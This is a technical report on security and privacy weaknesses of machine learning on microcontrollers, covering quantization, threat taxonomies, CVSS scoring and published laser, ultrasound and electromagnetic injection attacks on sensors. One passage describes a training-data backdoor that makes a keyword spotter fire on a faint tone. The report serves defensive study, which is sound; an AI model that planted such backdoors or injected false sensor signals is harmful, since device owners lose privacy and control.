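# Security and Privacy Weaknesses of Machine Learning on Microcontrollers, from Data Collection to Deployment

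## How a trained model gets onto a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip. It has a processor, flash storage that keeps its contents when the power is off, a little working memory (SRAM) and connections for sensors, and it usually does one job for years inside a thermostat, a pump or a watch. David, Duke and colleagues (2020) say in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* that there are over 250 billion microcontrollers in the world and that one typically costs less than a few dollars. TinyML is machine learning on such chips. It typically uses a neural network of a few hundred kilobytes or less to turn readings from a microphone, camera or motion sensor into an immediate decision.

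The best-known use of machine learning on microcontrollers is keyword spotting, the detection of phrases such as "OK Google". Warden (2018) explains in *Speech Commands* that sending every device's audio to a server all day would be expensive and would put private speech at risk. Instead, a small local model checks the sound continuously, and the device contacts a server only after a likely match. This keeps most speech off the network, but it also puts the model and the program around it in a device that anyone can buy and take apart.

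A keyword spotter passes through these stages on its way to the user:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sound at a microphone | Raw recordings |
| Labelling | Raw recordings | Short clips, each with its word |
| Training | Labelled clips | Weights in 32-bit floating point |
| Quantization and conversion | Weights and some sample clips | A model file of mostly 8-bit integers |
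| Building | Model file, runtime, application code | One firmware image |
| Installation | Firmware image | A working device |
| Inference | Live sound | A score for each word |
| Update | New firmware or a new model | A device with changed behaviour |

### From recordings to weights

Warden built a web page that showed volunteers one word at a time and recorded them for 1.5 seconds through their own phone or laptop microphone. A full session produced 135 clips in about six minutes. Warden accepted poor microphones and background noise because a product has to cope with both. He then deleted files too small to contain speech, cut each recording down to its loudest second, and paid crowd workers to type the word they heard, with one worker per clip. He kept only the clips where the typed word matched the expected one. The final collection has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers,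 with a random number in place of each speaker's name.

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard test for small chips, built partly on this collection. Its keyword model chooses among twelve outputs: ten command words, silence, and "unknown" for everything else. Signal-processing code first reduces one second of audio, or 16,000 samples, to a 49-by-10 grid, with ten numbers describing the sound in each of 49 short slices of time. Training software then adjusts the network's 38,600 parameters, nearly all of them weights, to bring its answers closer to the labels. The trained network reached 92.2% accuracy.

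The same benchmark includes a person detector of the kind a smart doorbell might use. It classifies 96-by-96-pixel pictures as "person" or "no person" with about 86% accuracy. The training pictures come from an existing public photo collection and are labeled "person" if someone fills more than 2.5% of the picture.

Training happens on much larger machines. *Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning* (Butt, Qayyum and colleagues, 2022) describes the general practice as training in a data centre or on a computing cluster, then compressing the result to kilobytes. Google's runtime for microcontrollers does not support training on the device. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) does include on-device training in its workflow, as an occasional last step for when live data drift away from the training data.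 For most products, then, the model is trained on machines that the device's owner never sees, and anyone who can tamper with the clips or the training code there can affect every unit made afterwards.

### Quantizing a weight by hand

A 32-bit weight takes four bytes, so the keyword model's parameters would fill about 154 KB. Quantization replaces each weight with a one-byte integer (int8), together with a rule for getting back to an approximate real number. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the rule as

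$$\text{real value} = \text{scale} \times (\text{integer} - \text{zero point})$$

The scale is the size of one step, and the zero point is the integer that represents the real number 0. For weights, the specification fixes the zero point at 0 and allows integers from −127 to 127, so the scale is usually the largest absolute weight divided by 127.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635, so the scale is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. Dividing another weight in the group, 0.2134, by the scale gives 42.68, which is rounded to 43 and stored in the model file. Reading it back gives 0.005 × (43 − 0) = 0.215, a change of 0.0016. A value inside the range changes by at most half a step, which is 0.0025 here. *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) states this bound in general form.

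A single outlier can make the rounding error much larger. If the largest weight were 6.35, the scale would be 0.05, and 0.2134 would become 4 and read back as 0.2, an error more than eight times as large as before. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this scheme, lists outliers as a common reason why rounding a finished model fails. It also lists layers in which the weights of some output channels have a range over a hundred times larger than those of others, because all the channels share a single scale. Google's specification now allows a separate scale for each channel.

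Activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, get a zero point anywhere from −128 to 127. Many are never negative, so a range centred on zero would leave half the integers unused. Once weights and activations are both int8, the chip can multiply them as integers, add the products in a 32-bit integer, and bring the sum back to 8 bits with a multiplication and a bit shift. None of this needs floating-point hardware, which many cheap microcontrollers lack.

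The speedup from int8 can decide whether the product works. *Edge Impulse* (2022), a paper about a TinyML development platform, reports that a keyword-spotting network on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense took 2,866 milliseconds per inference in floating point and 323 in int8. The clips last a second, so only the int8 version can keep up with live speech. On a Raspberry Pi Pico, the time fell from 5,700 to 1,118 milliseconds, which is still too slow.

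Developers can quantize a model after or during training. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished model. The converter can read the range of the weights directly, but the range of the activations depends on the input, so the developer also supplies representative samples, around 100 to 500 according to Google's *Post-training quantization*. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. The network computes its outputs with rounded numbers, but the training software updates full-precision copies of the weights, which settle at values that still work after rounding.

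Jacob and colleagues found that rounding after training worked well enough for large models but made small ones much less accurate. The losses in the benchmark are mild, however. Banbury and colleagues' keyword model went from 92.2% to 91.6% after quantization. Small models now fare better, probably in part because each channel has its own scale. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's training library, advise starting with post-training quantization because it is easier, and switching to quantization-aware training if accuracy suffers. A small change in average accuracy is weak evidence that the original and quantized models behave alike on every input, and attackers can exploit the difference by planting behaviour that appears only after rounding.

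### The model file, the runtime and the firmware

The converter writes a model file. Google's format was long known as TensorFlow Lite and was recently renamed LiteRT, according to *EdgeMark* (2025), a comparison of such tools. It is a binary layout that a program can read in place without unpacking. The file holds the operations in the order they run, the quantized weights, and their scales and zero points. The keyword model's file is 52.5 KB and the person detector's is 325 KB. Because the layout is public, anyone who has the file has the model for practical purposes. Butt and colleagues extracted the weights from a file of this type and loaded them into an ordinary trainable network to test white-box attacks, which require full knowledge of the model.

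Many microcontrollers have no file system, so Google's *Build and convert models* recommends converting the trained model into a C array, a list of byte values in the source code, and compiling it into the program. If the array is declared constant, it can stay in flash instead of taking up working memory.

The firmware also needs an inference runtime, the code that carries out the model's operations. David and colleagues built one such runtime, TensorFlow Lite Micro. At start-up, the application gives it the model, the set of operations the model uses, and a fixed block of working memory called the arena. The runtime plans where each intermediate result will go in the arena and allocates no memory after that, so memory fragmentation cannot crash a device that runs for months. For each inference, the application places its input in memory, calls the runtime, waits, and reads the scores. Google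 lists the core runtime's size as 16 KB on an Arm Cortex-M3 processor.

A compiler then combines the application, the runtime, the model and any radio software into a single firmware image, which the manufacturer writes into flash through a programming connection. Later changes can arrive the same way or over the air. Some tools translate the model into machine code instead of using a general runtime. The result can run faster, but the weights are mixed into the program, so a new model requires a new executable. David and colleagues kept the model separate partly so that an update in the field could replace one contiguous area of memory and leave the rest alone. An attacker who can write to that area can replace the model in the same way.

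### How small the devices are

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a phone with three microcontroller boards, including the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI, on which the benchmark's reference models run. This report adds two current chips with neural accelerators, which are circuits dedicated to neural-network arithmetic. Texas Instruments announced the first, the MSPM0G5187, on 10 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Texas Instruments launches two new microcontrollers to boost AI for edge devices*, 2026). It costs under $1 in quantities of a thousand (CNX Software, *Texas Instruments MSPM0G5187 and AM13Ex MCUs integrate TinyEngine NPU for Edge AI*, 2026). The figures for the second, the much larger STM32N647A0, come from STMicroelectronics' product page, *STM32N647A0*.

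| Device | Working memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |
| MSPM0G5187, with accelerator | 32 KB | 128 KB | 80 MHz |
| STM32N647A0, with accelerator | 4.2 MB | External | 800 MHz |

Huckelberry and colleagues put the gap between TinyML and larger edge devices at two to three orders of magnitude. The gap in working memory is wider for the phone in their table, which has about 12,000 times as much as the NUCLEO board, though its clock is only about 27 times faster. Memory is the tighter limit, and an accelerator does not remove it. The flash of the Texas Instruments chip can hold the 52.5 KB keyword model, but not that model's unquantized weights or the person detector.

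The STM32N6 family has far more memory but no built-in flash, according to *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML*. The program and model have to sit in a separate memory chip, and the wiring between that chip and the microcontroller is exposed. STMicroelectronics includes hardware that decrypts external memory as the processor reads it.

A phone's operating system gives each app its own view of memory, using hardware that translates every address. David and colleagues list virtual memory, file systems and operating systems among the features that embedded platforms often lack because they cost too much. A device also has less need for them when it runs one fixed program, compiled whole by a single team, because there are no third-party apps to isolate. But without isolation, a flaw in one part of the program can expose the rest. If the code that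 handles radio packets shares one open memory with the recordings, the model and the encryption keys, an attacker who takes over that code can reach all of them.

Newer chips are exceptions to Huckelberry and colleagues' general description of TinyML devices as lacking an operating system and memory isolation. Texas Instruments' MSPM0G5187, which sells for under a dollar, has a memory protection unit, a circuit that can block access to chosen address ranges. Its product page also lists secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up, and says the chip can run without an operating system or with FreeRTOS, a small task scheduler. The STM32N647A0 adds TrustZone, which divides the processor's work into a protected and an ordinary part. Developers still have to configure these features and build their firmware around them, and protective software takes up some of the few kilobytes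 of memory that the model also needs.

### What an attacker might want, and from where

The recordings are the most personal data on a keyword spotter, since the microphone picks up whatever people say near it. The training data may contain other people's voices, and a trained model can reveal traces of them. The weights are the product of costly data collection and training, and a copy makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the original model. Firmware contains the weights along with any keys and programming errors, and an attacker who replaces it controls the device. Outputs matter because a lock, alarm, or motor may act on them. The battery can also be attacked. Saha and colleagues note that a microcontroller can run for months or even years on a coin cell, but only if it does very little most of the time. Someone who repeatedly triggers the keyword, waking the larger processor behind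 it, can drain the battery without breaking into the device.

Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches the device either physically or remotely. Four kinds of access fit the pipeline better, including supply-chain and network access. A supply-chain attacker acts before the product exists, by contributing recordings, publishing a ready-made model, altering a software library or working in the factory, and can affect every device without going near a finished one. An attacker with network access can read the device's traffic or send it data, including false updates, but can't reach a device that has no radio or cable.

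An attacker can reach the sensor just by playing a sound near the microphone or holding a picture up to the camera. This takes no connection to the device and sometimes no equipment, and a designer cannot block it because the device has to sense its surroundings to work. An attacker who has the device in hand can also try its programming connector, measure its power use or disturb the chip while it runs. The easiest way to get a device is usually to buy one. The buyer can spend months on a single unit, and if the whole product line ships with the same firmware and keys, whatever they extract from that unit applies to the rest.

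## How the weaknesses are grouped and scored

Surveys group these weaknesses in different ways. Butt and colleagues group them by the property a system loses, such as privacy, and Huckelberry and colleagues by the part of the device under attack. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) groups them mainly by the attacker's target or aim. A designer who uses one of these schemes as a checklist will overlook whatever it leaves out.

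### Privacy, trustworthiness, security and robustness

Butt and colleagues take their four definitions from earlier work on AI:

- Privacy is the assurance that data from the device stay confidential.
- Security concerns attacks that take control of an application to get the output the attacker wants.
- Robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong.
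- Trustworthiness is the ability to show, in terms a person can understand, which factors led to a decision.

They look for all four across three phases. Pre-development runs from setting requirements to collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Development covers training and compression, and deployment covers choosing the hardware and running the model on it. Updates have no separate phase, although an update can change everything the three phases produced.

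The definition of trustworthiness is much narrower than the everyday meaning. Butt and colleagues also mention truthful output and transparency under this heading, but they test only explanation. In their experiments on recognising emotions in faces, they use a tool that estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. Someone who asks whether a doorbell camera is trustworthy probably wants to know whether it works reliably and where the pictures go. They would learn neither from an explanation of the model's answer, which can be clear even when the answer is wrong.

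Robustness is odd in a different way, because adversarial examples need an attacker and most researchers therefore treat them as a security problem. Butt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they separate them only to distinguish them from other security issues, but their list of security issues also includes adversarial examples. Their robustness group also includes failures with no attacker, such as errors on data unlike the training set. The split makes more sense if security is about who can interfere with the system and robustness is about how the model handles difficult inputs, whatever their source.

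A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, can belong to all four groups at once. Suppose someone contributes clips to a keyword spotter's training set, each containing a faint tone and labelled as the wake phrase. The finished model behaves normally until the tone is played, when it reports the wake phrase.

- It is a security failure because the attacker chooses the output.
- It is a robustness failure because a small addition to the sound changes the answer.
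- It is a trustworthiness failure because explanations of the model's answers to ordinary clips would give the owner no hint of the tone.
- It is a privacy failure because the device contacts a server after a match, so the tone can start the transmission of private speech.

Published surveys classify backdoors differently. Butt and colleagues put them under security. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list them twice, as adversarial attacks and as attacks on integrity. They also describe a 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues that treats backdoors as attacks on "model privacy".

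Model theft, by contrast, fits none of the four definitions well. Butt and colleagues define privacy as protecting the data a device generates, and their definition of security concerns an attacker who wants a particular output. Someone who copies the weights to sell a rival product takes no user data and changes no output. Butt and colleagues discuss stolen models when they cover remedies, but not in their list of problems.

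### Layers of the device and aims of the attacker

Huckelberry and colleagues group eleven attacks into three layers. The hardware layer contains side-channel attacks (which use information leaked by a chip's power use or radio emissions), reading the memory, writing false contents to it, and fault injection (physically disturbing the chip). The software layer contains eavesdropping, man-in-the-middle attacks (altering messages in transit or impersonating the device), and false model updates. The model layer contains adversarial examples, copying a model by querying it, backdoors, and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model).

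This arrangement is practical because each layer roughly matches who can fix its problems: the chip maker, the firmware developer or whoever trains the model. But it separates attacks that have the same goal. A thief who wants the weights can measure power use, read the flash, intercept an unencrypted update or query the model. These attacks span all three layers, so a company that protects only one may still have its model stolen through another.

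Tsiatsikas and colleagues use six categories: physical, intellectual property, adversarial, data privacy, integrity and availability. When a paper combines several techniques, they classify it by its main new method. For example, if researchers reconstruct a model from an app and then use it to craft adversarial examples, the paper goes in the intellectual property category.

| Weakness | Four groups | Three layers | Six categories |
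|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted in training | Security | Model | Adversarial and integrity |
| Adversarial example | Robustness, also security | Model | Adversarial |
| Copying a model through queries | No clear place | Model | Intellectual property |
| Copying a model from its power use | No clear place | Hardware | Physical |
| Draining the battery with costly inputs | No clear place | Not among the eleven | Availability |
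| Errors on unfamiliar data | Robustness | None | None |

Only the four-group scheme covers unintentional failures. The other two are better for finding attacks, and only the six-category scheme has a clear category for battery drain.

### What researchers have studied

Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, compared with 9 on security. Many of the security papers were about using TinyML to protect other systems, so fewer than 9 covered attacking and defending the devices themselves.

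Tsiatsikas and colleagues review the wider field of machine learning on phones, edge devices and microcontrollers. Their review covers 71 works from 2019 to 2025, apparently 10 earlier surveys and 61 technical papers. The technical papers came from 260 search results. Of these papers, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences.

There is no general shortage of defences, then, but the attack and defence papers focus on different problems. Six of the 17 attack papers cover adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers do. The one attack on availability has no matching defence either. Intellectual property is covered by 4 attack papers and 27 defence papers, which is 61% of the defences, although the review's abstract gives the share as half.

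Tsiatsikas and colleagues may have found no defences against adversarial examples partly because they admitted only papers about inference. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a study by Costa and Pinto that tested six such defences on quantized models, and four of the six act during training. With only 17 attack papers, the proportions would also shift noticeably if a few more had qualified.

Only two of the defence papers deal with TinyML, which is the more worrying number for microcontrollers. Both date from 2025 and address tampering. Much of the other work depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area like the one TrustZone provides. Thirteen papers improve or extend such environments, and 15 more split up a model so that some or all of it runs inside one. The cheapest microcontrollers have no such area, so a large share of the published defences can't be used on them.

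### How a severity score works

Huckelberry and colleagues also rate each of their eleven attacks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used standard for rating the severity of security flaws. FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports security incident response teams, maintains the standard. The survey uses version 3, in which an analyst makes eight choices about a flaw and a formula turns them into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

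Four of the choices describe how hard the attack is: how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (data or behaviour altered) and availability (the device stops working). The eighth, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system with the flaw. If it doesn't, the formula is

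$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)]$$

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times \text{access} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{privileges} \times \text{user action}$$

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

For the side-channel attack, Huckelberry and colleagues assume that the attack requires physical access (0.2), has high complexity (0.44), and needs no privileges (0.85) or user action (0.85). They rate the loss of confidentiality as high (0.56) and the losses of integrity and availability as zero. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.523. The sum is 4.118, which rounds up to 4.2, the score in the survey.

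| Attack | Access | Complexity | High loss of | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel, model extraction, model inversion | Physical | High | Confidentiality | 4.2 |
| Adversarial example, backdoor | Physical | High | Integrity | 4.2 |
| Reading memory | Physical | Low | Confidentiality | 4.6 |
| Fault injection | Physical | High | Integrity, availability | 5.7 |
| Writing memory | Physical | Low | Integrity, availability | 6.1 |
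| Eavesdropping | Adjacent network | Low | Confidentiality | 6.5 |
| Man in the middle | Adjacent network | High | Confidentiality, integrity | 7.5 |
| False model update | Adjacent network | High | All three | 7.5 |

The formula reproduces ten of the eleven scores. The exception is the man-in-the-middle attack, which should score 6.8, not 7.5. Its two high losses give an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.177, and access from an adjacent network (0.62) gives an exploitability of 1.620, for a sum of 6.797. The corrected score lowers the attack's severity from high to medium and leaves the false model update as the only high-severity attack in the survey. The score would be 7.5 if availability loss were also high, as it is for the false update, so the error may have come from copying or from filling out the calculator.

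### What the scores miss

FIRST doesn't explain why the formula has these constants. The formula's designers asked experts to rate real flaws, and mathematicians then fitted an equation to the ratings. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, checked the fit by having twelve experts compare 66 common types of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differed from the nearest ranking consistent with the experts' judgments by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. So the equation represents its maintainers' opinion of ordinary flaws quite well, but this is little evidence that it suits attacks on trained models. The 0.4-point gap between the scores for a side channel and for reading memory is also too small to mean much.

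The treatment of physical access is a larger problem for TinyML. FIRST gives physical access a value of 0.2 and internet access 0.85, because it assumes that far fewer people can get at a device than can reach it through a network. That is reasonable for a server in a locked room or an attack on one person's watch, but not for an attack on the model inside every watch of that type, since a thief can buy one. A physical attack that has low complexity, needs no privileges or user action, and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability still scores only 6.8 unless the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable part. Huckelberry and colleagues assume that it never does, so none of their eight physical attacks could have received a high rating, however bad the result.

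Their use of "physical" is also doubtful for some attacks. FIRST reserves the term for attacks in which someone must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. Someone who attacks through the sensor, for instance with a printed pattern, doesn't touch it. The other choices don't fit either, because they require a network connection or the ability to read, write or run something on the device. "Adjacent network" is perhaps the nearest match for an attack that works at a short distance, and using it would raise an adversarial example's score from 4.2 to 5.3. A backdoor is even harder to classify, because a supply-chain attacker can plant it before the device exists.

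Newer versions of the system don't solve this. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* still ranks remote attacks above physical ones for the same reason as before. Version 4.0 adds supplemental measures, but they don't change the final score, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023).

An organisation can adjust a base score to its own circumstances. If a loss of confidentiality would be catastrophic for it, the adjusted score for the side-channel attack rises from 4.2 to 6.0. This helps a company whose main asset is its model, but the adjustment doesn't account for the number of devices affected. FIRST says that the number of customers on a product line and any threat to life are outside the scope of CVSS, and that organisations should weigh them separately. Extracting a model from one unit therefore gets the same score however many units the manufacturer sold. The score also leaves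 out later attacks that use the stolen model. Huckelberry and colleagues note that a copied model makes adversarial examples and model inversion easier, yet they score its extraction only as a loss of confidentiality.

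## Sensors and the collection of data

Sensors record more than their task needs. A keyword spotter's microphone picks up arguments, phone calls and visitors who never agreed to a recording. A doorbell camera that only has to detect a person also captures faces and the neighbour's front door. *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on sensors (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lists research that used even motion sensors to work out what people typed and who they were. Sound also shakes a motion sensor slightly, and researchers have reconstructed speech from those vibrations, though only from within about a metre.

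### Who gets the recordings

Running a model on the device avoids routine uploads of private data, but recordings can still leave the device in other ways. Saha and colleagues argue that keeping the data on the device makes leaks less likely, and Butt and colleagues also list privacy among the benefits.

Developers need recordings to train a model. Saha and colleagues compare five tools for preparing this data, three of which can stream live readings from a device to the developer's computer. One of those three uses video to help label motion data, presumably because a graph of acceleration doesn't clearly show what the wearer was doing. A dataset of wrist movements may therefore include video of the people who made them. People also have to check the labels, as Warden's crowd workers did.

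Collection often continues after launch, because recordings of a model's mistakes are useful for retraining. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that it had heard more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from someone who reviewed them for a Google contractor. In 153 of them, nobody had clearly said "OK Google". The wake-phrase detector had triggered by mistake, and strangers heard private conversations as a result. Google said that its language experts review about 0.2% of audio clips and that the clips aren't linked to user accounts. But some contained addresses, which the journalists used to find the speakers.

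The device also holds some sound. One second of audio at 16,000 samples and two bytes per sample takes 32 KB, about the entire working memory of the Texas Instruments chip described earlier. A chip that small has to process sound in short pieces and overwrite them, which incidentally helps privacy. A larger chip can keep several seconds, and an attacker who controls its firmware can copy them out continuously.

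Even a model's outputs can reveal private information. A person detector produces only a yes or no, but a week of timestamped outputs shows when a house is usually empty.

### Collecting and keeping less

Data minimisation means collecting only what the task requires. A keyword spotter can reduce each second of sound to its 49-by-10 grid and discard the audio, which leaves 490 numbers instead of 16,000. The grid still contains enough information to recognise words, so it needs protection too. Developers who keep only the grids can no longer check a label by listening or change the signal processing later.

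Low-resolution cameras are a stronger measure. The benchmark's person detector uses pictures of 9,216 pixels, while one common camera sensor has about 5 million. A person who fills 2.5% of the small picture covers about 230 pixels, probably too few to identify them, though someone standing right at the door may still be recognisable. If software shrinks the picture, an attacker who takes over the firmware may be able to restore full resolution, which is impossible with a sensor that has few pixels. But a low-resolution camera will miss distant people and can't be used later for a more demanding task.

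A retention limit, a date by which the developer deletes recordings, reduces what a thief or a careless contractor can get. But the developer then can't check the deleted recordings if the product later fails for some accents, or if someone suspects that an outsider tampered with the training clips. Deleting the recordings also doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded, or anything a trained model has memorised.

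### From the physical world to the model

An attacker can also feed a sensor false data. In a typical sensor, a transducer turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal. In a microphone, the transducer is a thin membrane that bends with air pressure, and in an accelerometer it is a tiny mass on springs. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of interest. A converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and records it as a series of numbers. The model receives only those numbers, or features the firmware calculates from them.

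| Part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Transducer | It responds to the wrong kind of energy, or vibrates strongly at one frequency |
| Wiring | It acts as an antenna for radio interference |
| Amplifier | It distorts signals that are too strong or too fast |
| Filter | It lets through frequencies near its limit |
| Converter | It records a fast vibration as a slow or constant one |
| Power supply | Its fluctuations shift the readings |

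Xiao and colleagues divide the false signals into two types. The first is the kind of energy the sensor is meant to measure, but too strong or outside its frequency range, such as ultrasound at a microphone. The second is a different kind of energy, such as light at a microphone.

Ultrasound becomes audible because amplifiers are slightly non-linear: the output contains a small part proportional to the square of the input. Suppose the input is a fast ultrasonic wave whose strength $s(t)$ rises and falls with a recording of speech. Its square is

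$$[s(t)\cos(\omega t)]^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s(t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s(t)^2\cos(2\omega t)$$

The filter removes the second term, which oscillates even faster than the original wave. The first term changes only as fast as speech, so it passes through the filter, and the microphone outputs words that nobody in the room heard. The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for this attack is about 20 metres.

The converter's error is called aliasing. A wave of frequency $f$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, looks like one of frequency $|f - k f_s|$, where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. At 1,500 samples a second, a 5,000 Hz vibration looks like a 500 Hz one. A 4,500 Hz vibration looks like a constant value, because every sample falls at the same point in the wave's cycle.

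### Sound acting on motion sensors

An accelerometer measures how far a mass moves on springs, and sound can move the mass too. The effect is greatest at the sensor's resonant frequency, where small pushes add up. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels from a speaker 10 cm away and looked for false readings while the sensors lay still.

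In 15 models (75%), the filter let the vibration through and the readings oscillated. The researchers could use aliasing to turn these oscillations into a steady false value. They kept control for a second or two on sensors with a built-in converter, and for tens of seconds on sensors with a separate converter that sampled more regularly.

In 13 models (65%), the vibration overloaded the amplifier, which cut off one side of the wave more than the other. This shifted the wave's average away from zero, and the filter passed that average on as a constant acceleration. The researchers could therefore control the readings indefinitely. Only three models, all made for cars, produced no false readings. The two units of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can study one and use the results on another.

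The researchers then tested finished products. A $5 speaker playing a plain tone for about 40 minutes added 2,100 steps to a Fitbit that wasn't moving. They also played a sound file on a phone to disturb the phone's own accelerometer, and used the false readings to steer a toy car.

Precise control of a sensor is harder outside the laboratory. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, point out that earlier attacks ignored drift in the converter's timing, and that few had effectively controlled a motion sensor inside a real system. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes tests on finished products in which researchers controlled gyroscopes, which measure rotation, but could only disrupt accelerometers. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful attacks on accelerometers in work on extended-reality headsets. Disruption may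 be enough to do damage when a model uses the sensor to count steps or detect falls.

### Light acting on microphones

In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness in step with recorded speech. The microphone output the speech as if someone had spoken it. They opened a microphone to find out why. Light on its chip produced a current directly, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

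They tested 17 products, including smart speakers, phones and a thermostat. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised several different commands, normally four, three times in a row. All the devices responded at 30 cm. The most sensitive needed a tenth of the power of a legal US laser pointer, and the least sensitive needed twelve times the pointer's power. Two smart speakers responded to a pointer-strength beam at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor, though Xiao and colleagues' review gives the range as only 25 metres. The phones needed a stronger beam and responded only up to 5 or 10 metres.

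In a test closer to a real burglary, the researchers sent commands from a bell tower through a closed double-glazed window to a speaker on a sill 75 metres away. They worked at night for safety and needed a telescope, a large lens and a clear view of the microphone.

Most of these products are more powerful than a microcontroller, but the result matters for TinyML because each false command began with a wake phrase, which had to trigger the keyword spotter first.

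### Electromagnetic interference

Any wire can act as an antenna, and it picks up most when its length is close to a quarter of the signal's wavelength. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) studied this effect in sensors whose signals are a few millivolts. They injected false audio into microphone-equipped consumer devices from one to two metres away, according to USSLab, a research group that took part. They could also disturb implanted heart devices from that distance in open air, but only from about 5 cm in salt water, which better approximates the human body.

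An attacker can corrupt a camera's pictures by injecting electromagnetic signals into the cable that carries them to the processor. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced coloured stripes and noise in pictures from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer much more powerful than a microcontroller. With their equipment the stripes disappeared at 20 cm, but they cite other work in which similar attacks reached 10 metres. Interference can also enter through the power supply's ground wiring. *PowerRadio* (2024) reports using this route to add stripes to a surveillance camera's pictures and inject inaudible commands into conference microphones.

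Meeting the usual standards for electromagnetic compatibility doesn't prevent these attacks. The standards deal with accidental interference, and their tests cover only certain frequencies. An attacker can search for the frequency at which a particular device is most vulnerable.

### Why the model can't tell

A trained model is a fixed calculation, so if a voice and a laser produce the same numbers, even a very accurate model will give the same answer to both. Encryption and digital signatures don't prevent this, because they protect the numbers only after the analog-to-digital converter has produced them. According to the summary of *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, the step from physical quantity to electrical signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

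In practice, a false signal is rarely a perfect copy. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) describes a method that detects injected speech from traces the laser leaves in the audio. Xiao and colleagues also note that recognition models tolerate some corruption, so a crude false signal may not change the model's answer. But a detector for known traces may miss an attack that leaves different ones, and an ordinary keyword model has no output for marking a sound as fake. An attacker can also compute a false signal that exploits the model's weaknesses.

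### Protecting the sensor

**Shielding** is meant to stop a false signal before it reaches the electronics. Foam around an accelerometer absorbs sound but takes up space that a wristband may not have. *Banshee* (2026), a study of sound attacks on stabilised cameras, adds that such materials increase weight and cost, and that a strong enough sound may still get through. Microphones are harder to shield because they need an opening. An opaque barrier can block a laser beam while sound bends around it, but a thin covering isn't enough. A speaker with cloth over its microphones still recognised 39 of 40 laser commands at 20 metres, though it recognised only 27 commands at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

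Better filters and amplifiers remove the flaws that Trippel and colleagues exploited, but each change has a drawback. A filter with a lower cutoff frequency removes the signal from fast movements that the device may need to measure, a sharper filter needs more components, and stiffer springs make the sensor less sensitive. A filter placed after the amplifier can't undo clipping, because clipping has already turned the false signal into a constant value, which the filter passes as it would a real one. An amplifier that tolerates stronger signals uses more power and chip area.

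**Changing when the converter samples** costs much less. If it takes two samples half a vibration cycle apart, the errors from the vibration are equal and opposite, so averaging cancels them and leaves the much slower true movement. Random timing has a similar effect over many samples. Trippel and colleagues showed that both methods weaken the first attack and proposed sending them to existing products as firmware updates. Neither method stops the amplifier attack, and both require firmware that can control the converter's timing. Of the 20 sensor models they tested, 17 have a built-in converter whose timing the firmware can't control in this way, so the fix would reach few of them.

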